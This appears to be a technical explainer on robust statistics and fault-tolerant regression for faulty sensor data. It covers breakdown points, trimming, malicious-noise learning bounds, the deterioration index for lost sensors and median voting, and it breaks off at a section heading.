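$$\text{IF}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\,\delta_x\big) - T(F)}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\delta_x$ is a distribution that always gives $x$. For the average, the influence is $x - \mu$, which grows without bound. At 122 it is 102, and 5% of 102 is the 5.1 degrees found above. For the median of Gaussian readings, the influence is $1.25\sigma$ for any $x$ above the median and $-1.25\sigma$ for any $x$ below it. With $\sigma = 0.5$ the influence above the median is 0.63, and 5% of that is 0.031, close to the true shift of 0.033. The match is approximate because the influence function describes the limit as the contaminated fraction approaches zero.

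The *breakdown point* is the smallest fraction of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. One bad reading can do this to the average of $n$ readings, so the average has a breakdown point of $1/n$. The median's is one half, which *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) notes is the maximum for any estimate that shifts by the same amount as the data when a constant is added to every reading. When more than half the readings are faulty, they can look like a majority of good readings taken at a different temperature.

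A breakdown point doesn't describe errors that are large but finite, and Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, call it very pessimistic. They ask instead how many readings must change to move an estimate by a fixed amount. Suppose an error of 0.5 °C matters in the room. Changing one reading by 50 degrees moves the average that far. Moving the median that far takes about 34 of the 100 readings if someone replaces the coldest ones with high values, and about 41 if they choose which readings to replace at random.

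### Why some bias remains

As the number of readings grows, the median of the faulty record tends to 20.033 °C instead of 20 °C, a bias of 0.033 °C. At 100 readings this bias hardly matters, since the median's random error is about twice as large. From around 400 readings on, the bias is larger than the random error.

No estimator can remove this bias in general. For example, suppose two rooms are at 20.000 °C and 20.066 °C, and 5% of the readings in each are faulty. The faulty readings are slightly warm in the cooler room and slightly cool in the warmer one, in exactly the proportions that make the two records follow the same distribution. No estimator can then distinguish the rooms, however long the records are, so its error must be at least 0.033 °C in at least one of them. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) gives the general version,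 in which the gap between the two true means is proportional to the contamination. The median's worst-case bias equals this minimum.

Nearly all the faults in this argument lie within 1.5 °C of the true temperature, so they are hard to distinguish from good readings. Obvious faults, such as a sensor stuck at 122, are easier to deal with, provided the estimator can give them no influence at all. The median and the Huber loss cannot, because they cap a distant reading's influence but keep it at that cap however far away the reading is.

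Tukey's estimator and *least trimmed squares* can both ignore distant readings. Tukey's estimator uses a loss that becomes flat for large errors. Least trimmed squares averages the $h$ readings that have the smallest sum of squared errors around their own average and discards the rest. Klooster and Nielsen compared the two in simulations with 20% bad readings, all placed one or three standard deviations above the largest good reading. The table gives the bias, measured in standard deviations of the good readings.

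| Estimator | Margin 3, 25 readings | Margin 3, 400 readings | Margin 1, 25 readings | Margin 1, 400 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.97 | 1.18 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Median | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Huber | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Tukey | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Least trimmed squares | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

These results assume that the noise level is known and that least trimmed squares keeps the correct 80%. In practice, the noise level and the share of readings to keep must both be estimated from the contaminated data. When Klooster and Nielsen estimated the noise level with a standard robust method, the faults inflated the estimate, and Tukey's estimator then treated the nearer faults as plausible readings. With the smaller margin, its bias was still 0.39 at 6,400 readings. Least trimmed squares kept its low bias even with an estimated $h$, but all the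 bad readings in these tests lay outside the good range, which suits this method.

Some faults inside the normal range leave a pattern that an estimator can use. If a sensor has an intermittent offset, its faulty readings have the same noise as its good ones, but around a different centre. They therefore can't take the special shape that made the two rooms indistinguishable. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (2026) reports that under this assumption the error can shrink to zero with more data when the noise follows a Gaussian or a Laplace distribution (a similar curve with a sharper peak and heavier tails). A sensor that repeats one exact value doesn't satisfy the assumption, because its readings have no noise.

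### Faults in the target and faults in the inputs

Fitting a relationship involves two kinds of measurement. In the heating example from the first section, the metered demand is the *target* and the outdoor temperature is the *input*. The same fault has very different consequences depending on which of the two it affects.

Let the true relation be $y = x$, with no noise and with inputs of mean 0 and variance 1. In 5% of the rows, the input sensor was stuck at 10, but the target is correct. Least squares computes the slope as the covariance of input and target divided by the variance of the input. The faulty rows add nothing to the covariance, because a constant input says nothing about the target, but they add a great deal to the variance:

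$$\text{slope} = \frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.05 \times 10^2 - 0.5^2} = \frac{0.95}{5.70} \approx 0.17$$

The fitted line is now nearly useless. For a correct input of 2, it predicts 0.25.

Ordinary noise in the input flattens the line too, but only slightly. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, the variance of the input rises to 1.04 and the slope becomes $1/1.04 = 0.96$. More rows don't reduce this bias either, but averaging several readings for each input does. Averaging four readings per row halves the standard deviation of the noise and brings the slope to 0.99. Averaging doesn't correct a stuck sensor, because all four readings have the same wrong value, such as 10.

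Now suppose the inputs are correct and 5% of the targets are stuck at 10. Least squares gives a slope of 0.95, which is nearly right, and an intercept of 0.5, which is too high. The Huber loss with a threshold of 0.5 restores the slope to 1 and reduces the intercept to 0.03.

The Huber loss is much less effective against the stuck input. A fit with any of these losses balances the pulls of all the rows on the slope:

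$$\sum_i x_i\,\psi(y_i - a - b x_i) = 0$$

where $a$ is the intercept and $b$ the slope. The Huber loss limits $\psi$ but not the $x_i$ in front of it. A row whose input is stuck at 10 can therefore pull on the slope ten times as hard as a row with an input of 1 and an error just as large. Statisticians call such a row a *leverage point*. The table shows the fitted slope when 5% of the inputs are stuck at various values. "Absolute error" is the loss $|e|$, the regression counterpart of the median, and the last column is the regression form of least trimmed squares.

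| Input stuck at | Least squares | Huber, threshold 1 | Absolute error | Trimmed squares, keeping 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

Lowering the Huber threshold helps only if the stuck value is not too large. With a stuck value of 10, a threshold of 0.2 gives a slope of 0.89, and as the threshold approaches zero the fit approaches that of absolute error. But each row's pull on the slope is limited to the threshold times the size of its input. Good inputs have an average size of 0.8, so the 95% of rows that are good can exert a combined pull of at most 0.76 times the threshold. The faulty rows exert 0.05 times the stuck value times the threshold. Once the stuck value passes about 15, the faulty rows outweigh the good ones at any threshold. An error code of −999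 in an input column is far beyond that limit in magnitude.

The perfect scores for absolute error also depend on the targets having no noise. With ordinary target noise of 0.2, the slope at a stuck value of 10 drops from 1.00 to 0.82.

Rousseeuw (1984) states in *Least Median of Squares Regression* that regression has a breakdown point of zero under squared error, absolute error and the Huber loss, because a single input far enough from the rest can ruin the fit. In the paper's example, 30 good points follow $y = x + 2$ with a little noise, and 20 bad points cluster around $x = 7$, $y = 2$. Least squares gives a slope of −0.47, and the Huber fit is virtually the same line. The points with the largest errors from the least-squares line are good ones, so fitting the line and then deleting the worst-fitting rows would remove good data.

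In *Robust algorithms for Regression, Classification and Clustering*, the scikit-learn-extra documentation warns that regression with robust losses withstands outliers in the target but not in the inputs. Software users can easily miss this limitation.

### Trimming the worst rows

For regression, least trimmed squares chooses the line with the smallest sum over the $h$ best-fitting rows:

$$\min_{a,b} \sum_{i=1}^{h} r^2_{(i)}$$

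where $r^2_{(1)} \le r^2_{(2)} \le \dots$ are the squared errors in ascending order. In the stuck-input example, the true line fits 95% of the rows exactly. If $h$ is 90% of the rows, the true line has a trimmed sum of zero, and no other line does. The stuck rows drop out whether they read 10 or −999. With $h$ just over half the rows, the breakdown point is close to one half.

Trimming can make estimates much less precise when the data are clean. For estimating a single value with $h$ near half the readings, Klooster and Nielsen cite an efficiency of about 7%, which means trimming needs roughly 14 times as much data as the average to be equally precise. A larger $h$ discards fewer good rows but tolerates fewer faults, and if $h$ exceeds the number of good rows, some faulty ones have to stay in. Trimming is also harder to compute, because there are about 75 million ways to keep 95 rows out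 of 100. Practical programs start from many small random subsets, fit a line to each, keep the $h$ rows closest to it, and refit until the selection stops changing, though they may still miss the best fit.

An alternative that takes less computation is to remove rows with extreme inputs and then fit with an ordinary robust loss. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (2020) proves that such a filter can make Huber regression robust to faults in both inputs and targets. In the stuck-input example, dropping every input beyond 4 would restore the slope to 1, but it would also drop real extremes, such as heat-wave days.

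Trimming whole rows also becomes wasteful with many sensors. Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026), in *Cellwise Outliers*, consider a table in which each cell, meaning one sensor's reading in one row, is bad with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. With $d$ sensors, the share of rows that contain at least one bad cell is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^d$$

When 5% of cells are bad, 51% of rows contain at least one bad cell if there are 14 sensors, and 97% do if there are 70. Least trimmed squares needs a majority of entirely good rows, so it can fail with 14 sensors even though 95% of the readings are correct. Hubert and colleagues also prove that no regression method with two common symmetry properties can tolerate bad cells in more than a fraction of about $1/(p+1)$ of each column, where $p$ is the number of inputs. The first property is that rescaling the target rescales the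 fitted coefficients by the same factor. The second is that adding a linear function of the inputs to the target adds that function's coefficients to the fitted ones.

Their remedy, cellwise least trimmed squares, gives up one of these properties. It first flags cells that disagree with the other sensors in the same row, replaces them with estimates from those sensors, and then applies ordinary trimming. It repairs new inputs the same way before prediction. The formula assumes that sensors fail independently. If all 14 sensors instead fail together in 5% of the rows, as sensors on a shared power supply might, trimming loses only those rows, but the repair step has no good readings in them to work from.

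### Random mistakes and malicious ones

Computer scientists found a similar division between harmless and harmful errors in classification, where a learner sees labeled examples, such as machines marked "failing" or "working", and has to find a rule that predicts the label. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) assumed that the inputs are correct and that each label is flipped independently with probability $\eta$. They showed that learning is possible for any $\eta$ below one half.

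The method is to choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Consider a rule that is truly wrong on a fraction $d$ of examples. It disagrees with a noisy label either when the rule is wrong and the label right, or when the rule is right and the label wrong, so its rate of disagreement is

$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta)$$

The correct rule disagrees with the labels at rate $\eta$, and every other rule disagrees more often. With 30% of labels flipped, the correct rule disagrees with 30% of them and a rule with a 10% error disagrees with 34%. The flips shrink the gap between the two rules from 10 percentage points to 4, but the correct rule still disagrees least, so enough examples will identify it. Under a bound like Angluin and Laird's, choosing among 1,000 rules with a target error of 10% and 95% confidence takes at most about 100 examples without noise and about 13,000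 with 30% of labels flipped. Finding the best rule can also take an impractical amount of computing.

Kearns and Li (1993) studied a much harsher model in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. With probability $\beta$, an adversary replaces each example, both input and label, with anything it chooses. They proved that if $\beta$ is at least $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the target error and not the contamination, no algorithm can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$. For example, an algorithm can guarantee an error below 10% only if fewer than 1 in 11 examples are bad.

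Their proof works like the two rooms. Suppose a machine is failing either whenever it is hot or whenever it is loud, and the learner has to find out which. In the first case, 90% of failing machines are hot and loud and 10% are hot and quiet, while 90% of working machines are cool and quiet and 10% are cool and loud. In the second case, the roles of heat and loudness are reversed. The adversary corrupts 1 example in 11. If heat is the true cause, it adds cool, loud machines labelled "failing" and hot, quiet machines labelled "working". If loudness is the cause, it does the opposite. The learner then sees the same data in both cases:

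| Machine | Share of "failing" examples | Share of "working" examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hot and loud | 9/11 | 0 |
| Hot and quiet | 1/11 | 1/11 |
| Cool and loud | 1/11 | 1/11 |
| Cool and quiet | 0 | 9/11 |

A rule based on heat is perfect in the first case, but in the second it misses 10% of failing machines and raises false alarms on 10% of working ones. More examples would not change these fractions. But Kearns and Li also show that the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples reaches an error below $\varepsilon$ if $\beta$ is under $\varepsilon/4$, so even malicious errors do only limited damage when their rate is low.

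### When most targets are wrong

The adversary in that proof needs to know which input goes with which label. d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, remove this knowledge. In their model, the targets are a linear function of $d$ inputs plus an error, and the errors are fixed before anyone draws the inputs. Only a fraction $\alpha$ of the errors has to be small, and the rest can be as large as one likes. For Gaussian inputs, they prove that Huber regression recovers the coefficients with a squared error of order

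$$\frac{d}{\alpha^2 n}$$

so the error goes to zero as the number of rows $n$ grows, even if 90% of the targets are corrupt.

With one input, a rough calculation shows where $\alpha^2$ comes from. Each corrupt row pulls on the slope with a force of at most the threshold times its input. Since the errors in the targets don't depend on the input, these forces point up about as often as down, and their sum over $n$ rows grows only like $\sqrt{n}$. The $\alpha n$ good rows pull the slope back towards its true value with a force proportional to $\alpha n$ times the slope's error. The two forces balance when the slope's error is about $\sqrt{n}/(\alpha n) = 1/(\alpha\sqrt{n})$, which gives a squared error of about $1/(\alpha^2 n)$. If only 10% of the targets are good, one therefore needs about 100 times as many rows for the same accuracy as when all are good.

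Electrical interference that adds spikes to the target at random times meets these conditions well, but a stuck meter doesn't. If the true value is $x$ and the meter reads 10, the error is $10 - x$, which depends on the input. When 5% of the targets are stuck, the Huber loss still works, as in the example above. When 90% are stuck, the flat line $y = 10$ fits most of the data perfectly, and Huber regression will produce something close to it.

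The model in the Gaussian result also has no intercept. Errors that always push the target upwards largely cancel in the slope, but they would still raise the overall level, just as one-sided faults shift the median in the room example. For more general inputs, d'Orsi and colleagues require that errors are symmetric around zero and that no small group of rows carries most of the information about a coefficient. A record with only three very hot days does not meet the second requirement for any coefficient that describes demand in extreme heat, because faults on those three days could corrupt all the relevant data.

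### Where broken hardware fits

Kearns and Li defend their pessimistic model partly by citing hardware errors, which may be rare but can corrupt data in unpredictable ways. However, a broken sensor's errors are not chosen to mislead, so they are unlikely to produce the exact mixture of readings that makes two explanations indistinguishable. Many faults are crude enough for a range check to remove. But few are as harmless as a random label flip. Angluin and Laird note that their model does not cover a noisy line that alters the inputs as well as the labels.

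The assumption that hardware most often breaks is that faults affect each reading independently. Consider a program that removes faults by taking the median of every nine consecutive hourly readings. If each reading has an independent 5% chance of being stuck at 122, most of the nine are faulty in about 1 in 30,000 windows. If the same 5% comes as one run of five hours in a hundred, five of the 92 windows, or about 1 in 18, contain the whole run and have a median of 122. The median of all hundred readings is the same in both cases. Statements about $\varepsilon$ therefore apply to the data an algorithm combines in one step, which may be a short window, a single day or one sensor's column. Kearns and Li note that their results extend to an adversary who corrupts a fixed share of the whole sample, which covers such bursts.

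Robust methods also assume that most of the data are good. A constant offset affects all of a sensor's readings, so the corrupted fraction $\varepsilon$ is 1 for that sensor, and the median is shifted as much as the average. Adding data from other sensors can produce a good majority only if most of those sensors work, and in 2025 fewer than a quarter of the freeway loop detectors in Los Angeles and Ventura counties worked.

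The contamination model also assumes that the true value has no effect on whether a reading is bad. This fails when a flood destroys the river gauge measuring it. Learning theory has a model for such cases called *nasty noise*, in which an adversary sees the whole sample and chooses which examples to corrupt. In *malicious noise*, the examples are selected at random and the adversary chooses only their replacements. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an efficient algorithm can handle one kind of noise, another efficient algorithm can handle the other at the same noise rate and with nearly the same accuracy. The result applies to learners that have to succeed on every possible distribution of inputs.

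When the learner is designed for one known distribution, however, efficient algorithms can tolerate a higher rate of malicious noise than of nasty noise on some problems, under a standard assumption from cryptography. Blanc and colleagues construct such problems for any chosen ratio between the two rates. The gap shrinks to a factor of two for algorithms whose output doesn't change when someone adds the same input twice with opposite labels.

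These guarantees weight errors by how often each input occurs, so if floods are rare, a model can meet the guarantees and still be wrong about every flood.

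## Theory: losing an input sensor after the model is trained

A model fitted to clean data can still fail when one of its input sensors later breaks. Robust losses don't prevent this because they only limit the influence of bad rows, and on clean data they give nearly the same weights as least squares. The damage depends on how the model spreads its weights over the sensors, which clean data can leave largely undetermined.

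### Four identical sensors

Žliobaitė and Hollmén (2013), in *Fault Tolerant Regression for Sensor Data*, studied linear models, which predict a target as a weighted sum of $r$ sensor readings:

$$\hat y = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_rx_r$$

They rescale the target and every input to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a model that always predicts the mean has an expected squared error of 1. They assume the system knows when a sensor has failed and substitutes the sensor's average, which is 0 on this scale. They say this substitution is popular in industry because it is so simple.

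In their example, four sensors all report the target exactly, so $x_1 = x_2 = x_3 = x_4 = y$. Any weights that add up to 1 then give perfect predictions. One model uses a single sensor, with weights (1, 0, 0, 0). Another gives every sensor a weight of ¼. A third has large weights, both positive and negative (2, −1.5, 1, −0.5).

If sensor $i$ fails, its term drops out of the sum. The prediction becomes $(1-b_i)\,y$, and the expected squared error is $b_i^2$. If each sensor is equally likely to be the one that fails, the expected errors are:

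- one sensor: $(1+0+0+0)/4 = 0.25$
- equal weights: $4 \times 0.0625/4 = 0.0625$
- large weights: $(4+2.25+1+0.25)/4 = 1.875$

When several sensors fail, the error is the square of the sum of their weights, averaged over all the combinations of sensors that could have failed.

| Sensors lost | One sensor | Equal weights | Large weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1.88 |
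| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 2.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model with large weights does worse after losing one sensor than after losing all four. (The formula printed beside the paper's graph gives 1.3 for one lost sensor. It also gives 0.4 for four, which is impossible, because a model without inputs can only predict the mean.)

With a little sensor noise, the large weights would do worse than the equal weights even when no sensor is missing. If each sensor has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the squared error is 0.30 for the large weights and 0.01 for the equal weights, so least squares would avoid the large weights here if it had enough rows. In other problems, large weights of opposite sign are correct.

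### Why correlated inputs can make the loss worse

Suppose two thermometers sit at the bottom and top of a mast, their readings have a correlation of 0.98, and the target depends only on the difference between them. With all variables standardized, the target is exactly $y = 5x_1 - 5x_2$, where $x_1$ is the bottom reading and $x_2$ is the top reading. If the top thermometer fails and the system substitutes its average reading, the model predicts $5x_1$. Its error is then $5x_2$, and its expected squared error is 25, compared with 1 for always predicting the target's mean.

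The two large terms normally almost cancel, and the failure removes one of them. Žliobaitė and Hollmén's formula for the expected error after $m$ of $r$ sensors fail at random measures how much a model relies on such cancellation:

$$E_m = \left(1-\frac{m}{r}\right)E_0 + \frac{m}{r} + \frac{m(r-m)}{r(r-1)}\,D$$

Here $E_0$ is the error with all sensors working, and $D$ is what they call the *deterioration index*:

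$$D = -\beta^T(\Sigma - I)\beta = -\sum_{i \ne j} b_i b_j \rho_{ij}$$

where $\beta$ is the list of weights, $\Sigma$ the matrix of correlations between the inputs, $I$ the identity matrix and $\rho_{ij}$ the correlation between sensors $i$ and $j$.

The proof splits the squared error into the variance of the prediction, minus twice its covariance with the target, plus the variance of the target. The prediction's variance contains a term $b_i^2$ for each sensor and a term $b_ib_j\rho_{ij}$ for each pair. A sensor's own term remains if that sensor works, which has probability $(r-m)/r$, but a pair's term remains only if both sensors work, which is less likely. If the pair terms are negative, they reduce the variance, so losing them faster than the single terms makes the predictions vary more.

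With uncorrelated inputs, $D$ is zero and the error rises in a straight line from $E_0$ to 1. A positive $D$ bends the curve above that line, and a negative $D$ bends it below. In the four-sensor example, $D$ is 0 for the single sensor, −0.75 for equal weights and 6.5 for large weights. For the mast it is 49, and the formula gives $0.5 + 0.5 \times 49 = 25$, as before. Correlation between sensors therefore helps if the model treats them as substitutes for each other and hurts if it subtracts one from another.

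Setting $E_m$ to 1 shows how many failures make a model worse than always predicting the mean. When $D$ is positive, the number is anything above

$$\frac{(r-1)(1-E_0)}{D}$$

When $D$ is zero or negative, this never happens on average, provided the model beats the mean to begin with.

### Keeping the weights small

The index also equals the sum of the squared weights minus the variance of the predictions. An accurate model can't reduce that variance much, because its predictions have to follow the target. It can often reduce the squared weights. *Ridge regression* does so by adding a penalty to least squares, minimizing

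$$\sum (y - \hat y)^2 + \lambda \sum_i b_i^2$$

where a larger $\lambda$ gives smaller weights.

Žliobaitė and Hollmén also recommend applying *principal component analysis* (PCA) first. PCA replaces the sensors with weighted combinations of them, ordered by variance, and the model keeps only those with the most variance. For the four identical sensors, the first combination is their sum, so the model gives them equal weights. The discarded combinations are mostly the small differences between correlated sensors that large opposite weights depend on.

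They tested the method on six datasets, choosing at random which sensors failed and averaging over 100 runs. They kept half the components and set $\lambda$ to 200. "Failures tolerated" in the table is the number of lost inputs at which the model became worse than always predicting the mean.

| Dataset | Inputs | Least squares: clean error | Index | Failures tolerated | PCA and ridge: clean error | Index | Failures tolerated |
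|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | 70 | 0.41 | 7.44 | 6 | 0.47 | −0.25 | Any number |
| Same, plus last hour's target | 71 | 0.34 | 5.57 | 6 | 0.42 | −0.34 | Any number |
| Catalyst | 13 | 0.43 | 1.71 | 5 | 0.51 | −0.11 | Any number |
| Wine quality | 10 | 0.73 | 0.18 | Any number | 0.83 | −0.07 | Any number |
| Computer activity | 19 | 0.28 | −0.11 | Any number | 0.31 | −0.31 | Any number |
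| Simulated | 30 | 0.12 | 7.58 | 3 | 0.23 | −0.32 | Any number |

For the chemical plant, the threshold formula gives 5.5, which matches the six failures in the test. With the extra input, the formula gives 8.3, so the actual model failed somewhat sooner than expected. The choice of method made little difference for the wine and computer data, whose inputs are weakly correlated.

The robust models pay for their tolerance with a higher clean error, which nearly doubles on the simulated data. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often sensors fail. If model A is more robust and model B is more accurate on clean data, A has the lower expected error once more than

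$$m^* = (r-1)\,\frac{E_0^A - E_0^B}{D^B - D^A}$$

sensors are missing. (The 2013 paper states this rule the wrong way round, recommending A for *fewer* failures.) For the chemical plant, $m^*$ is about 0.5, so PCA with ridge is already the better choice when a single sensor out of 70 is down. Ridge without PCA had a clean error of 0.38 there, lower than that of least squares, and tolerated 29 failures. The pair recommend it when failures are rare.

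PCA can't help when the target depends on small differences between inputs. The sum of the two thermometers on the mast has nearly all the variance but contains no information about the target. A model that keeps only the sum always predicts the target's mean, so losing a thermometer doesn't change its predictions.

$\lambda$ can also be calculated from the probability $p$ that a sensor is missing. Žliobaitė and Hollmén (2014), in *Optimizing regression models for data streams with missing values*, derived the best weights when each sensor is missing independently with this probability. With $n$ training rows, they are the ridge regression weights for $\lambda = np/(1-p)$, each divided by $1-p$. For the four identical sensors and $p = 0.5$, each weight is 0.4. The weights add up to 1.6 because, on average, half the terms are missing. The expected error is 0.20, compared with 0.31 for weights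 of ¼. (The paper gives 0.22 because it rounds an intermediate value.) However, the error is 0.36 when all four sensors work.

Another way to prepare a model for losing a sensor is to set random inputs to zero during training, a form of *dropout*. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) shows that in linear regression with standardized inputs, this is equivalent to ridge regression. Brandt and colleagues tried it on neural networks.

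### A weather station in Finland

Žliobaitė and Hollmén also used data with real gaps, from a research station at Hyytiälä in Finland. The task was to estimate solar radiation from 39 weather sensors, which report every half hour. They fitted the models to complete rows from two years and tested them on the next three years, in which 65% of the rows had at least one reading missing. The errors are again on a scale where predicting the mean gives an error of about 1.

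| Model | Index in training | Error on complete rows | Error on rows with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, all sensors | 303 | 0.28 | 11.21 |
| Least squares, the 20 sensors most correlated with the target | 575 | 0.35 | 23.88 |
| Ridge, all sensors | 1.61 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| PCA | −0.20 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| PCA and ridge | −0.22 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Least squares with all sensors did best in cross-validation, which tests each model on training rows left out of the fit. But the index, computed from the same training data, indicated that it was a risky choice. Selecting the 20 most informative sensors made the problem worse, perhaps because sensors that track the target well also tend to track each other.

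Žliobaitė, Hollmén and Junninen (2014), in *Regression models tolerant to massively missing data*, repeated the study with data from 2005 to 2013, this time predicting radiation as a percentage of its theoretical maximum. Least squares had a typical error of 17.9 percentage points on complete rows and 233.4 on rows with gaps. PCA with ridge had an error of 19.6 on complete rows and 19.4 on rows with gaps, and always predicting the mean had an error of 22.9. PCA with ridge was therefore far safer than least squares, but only about 15% better than predicting the mean, which uses no inputs.

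The target is always between 0 and 100, so an error of 233 means some predictions were far outside this range. Limiting predictions to this range would have capped the error at 100. The paper describes such a step, but it can't have been applied to the predictions behind these figures.

The Finnish sensors also violate the assumption of independent failures, since Žliobaitė and colleagues found that temperature readings from different heights often went missing together, possibly because of power cuts. Suppose each of the four identical sensors is missing 10% of the time. If they fail independently, the expected error is 0.03 with equal weights, 0.10 with one sensor and 0.69 with large opposite weights. If all four always fail together, the expected error is 0.10 for every model, so spreading the weights no longer reduces it and large opposite weights no longer increase it.

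Substituting the average is also crude when correlated sensors still work. For the mast, the best linear estimate of the missing $x_2$ is $0.98x_1$, which reduces the model's error from 25 to 0.99. *Online and Batch Learning Algorithms for Data with Missing Features* (2011) proposes a similar substitute, an average of neighbouring sensors. Žliobaitė and Hollmén reject such estimates for live use because 70 sensors can fail in $2^{70}$ combinations, each with its own model. But these models don't all have to be prepared in advance, since the correlation matrix is enough to compute a linear estimate for whichever combination occurs. The shared gaps at Hyytiälä are a stronger objection, because the neighbouring sensors' readings are often missing too.

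These results apply only to linear models trained on complete rows. A flexible model trained on data with substituted values can learn to adjust for them. *Random features models* (2024) cites a proof that, with enough data, such a model can make the best possible predictions under almost any fixed rule for filling gaps.

### When nobody notices the failure

A stuck sensor whose value still reaches the model does much more damage than one whose reading is replaced by its average. If sensor $i$ sticks at $c$ standard deviations from its mean, the expected squared error in the four-sensor example is $b_i^2(1+c^2)$. With $c = 10$, every error for one lost sensor is 101 times as large as when the average is used. The errors are about 6.3 with equal weights, 25 with one sensor and 189 with large weights. Small weights still help, but even the best of these models has about six times the error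 of predicting the mean.

The median of the four readings has no error because three of them equal $y$, so both middle values do too. With ordinary noise of 0.2, a sensor stuck far above the others shifts the median by only about 0.08.

Chemical plants have long used the same idea with three sensors. *Use middle signal selection to improve pH measurement reliability* describes control loops with three pH electrodes that act on the middle reading. This works even if a broken electrode is stuck at the desired value, such as 7. When the true pH changes, the readings from the two working electrodes move together, and one of them becomes the middle reading.

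The median works only when the sensors measure the same quantity, so it can't replace either thermometer on the mast, where the difference between them is the useful signal. It also fails when too many sensors are wrong in the same direction. If two of four sensors stick at 10, the median is halfway between 10 and the true value, and its expected squared error is 25, the same as the average's. If one sticks at 10 and the other at −10, the median is still exact.

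Knowing how sensors usually fail can help break such ties. *Reconfiguring redundancy management*, a NASA patent from 1982, describes a system that takes medians over groups of three sensors. If one median exceeds the others by more than a failed sensor's signal level, the system uses that median. Otherwise, it uses the lowest. The design tolerates two sensors that have dropped to zero, but only one that has jumped to its limit.

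Sharing sensors between systems adds another risk. AIChE's *What Is the Real Risk Reduction for 3 Sensors Using the Mid-Value* (2021) describes plants that use the same three sensors both for control and for an emergency shutdown that requires two of them to agree. If two sensors fail in the same way, they could give the controller a wrong reading and also prevent the shutdown meant to protect against control errors.

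Two faulty sensors can agree with each other and still give plausible readings. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, ice blocked two of an Airbus A320's angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which air meets the aircraft, before the plane crashed off Perpignan in 2008. Code7700's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* gives their readings as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, both plausible for cruising flight. With two sensors stuck at those values, the median of the three readings stays between 3.8 and 4.2 degrees whatever the third sensor measures.

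## Experiments with faulty readings in the training data

Researchers measure the harm from faulty training data by training a model on data that contains bad readings and then testing it on good data. Most add the bad readings themselves so they know which ones are bad. Xie and colleagues did this too, but they also had recordings from a microphone that had actually failed. The US Army Research Laboratory had recorded footsteps outdoors with four microphones, and the task was to distinguish people walking alone from people leading an animal.

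### A weight for every training sample

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Corrupted samples can pull this boundary out of place. Xie and colleagues give each training sample $n$ a weight $\eta_n$ between 0 and 1, and they estimate the weights and the boundary together:

1. Within each class, the algorithm splits the samples at random into two groups. For a sample in one group, it adds up the distances to the $k$ nearest samples in the other. An isolated sample has a large sum, $d_n$.
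2. It fits an ordinary classifier with every weight set to 1.
3. It recalculates the weights. A sample's weight rises with

$$\lambda_n\,(y_n f(x_n) - 1) - \mu h_n$$

   where $y_n$ is the label (1 or −1), $f(x_n)$ is the classifier's output, $\lambda_n$ is the sample's importance for the boundary, $h_n$ is a logarithmic measure of $d_n$, and $\mu$ sets how much isolation counts. A sample therefore loses weight if it lies on the wrong side of the boundary or far from the rest of its class.
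4. It refits the classifier, multiplying each sample's contribution by its weight.
5. It adjusts $\lambda_n$ and $\mu$ and returns to step 3. Two constraints guide the adjustment. The weighted distances must stay below a limit, and the weights must add up to a required minimum, since otherwise weights of zero would satisfy the first constraint.

In the simulation, the two classes were overlapping clouds of 100 points each. Between 20% and 50% of the training points were anomalies, which lay on a thin ring around both clouds and had random labels. The joint method made fewer errors on clean test points than either the SVM or robust outlier detection (ROD), an earlier method that needs the expected share of outliers as a setting. But the ring makes the anomalies easy to detect. At a radius of 55, one of those tested, it lies so far outside the clouds that a simple distance cut-off would remove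 every anomaly.

The footstep recordings were a harder test. Xie and colleagues trained on 25 subjects from each class and tested on the remaining 100, with 24 overlapping segments per subject. The table gives the percentage of test segments each method classified correctly.

| Microphone | SVM | Screening, then SVM | ROD, best setting | Joint method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 78.4 |
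| 2 | 60.8 | 70.3 | 76.5 | 82.1 |
| 3 | 60.5 | 56.5 | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| 4 (failed) | 59.6 | 76.5 | 73.2 | 80.1 |
| All four | 75.9 | 75.2 | 79.8 | 84.0 |

Since 59% of the test segments came from people walking alone, always answering "alone" would score 59%. The SVM trained on the failed microphone's recordings scored barely higher, while the joint method reached 80.1%. The joint method assumes clean test data, but the failed microphone also recorded the test segments, so 80.1% may not be its accuracy on good readings only.

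### Screening first

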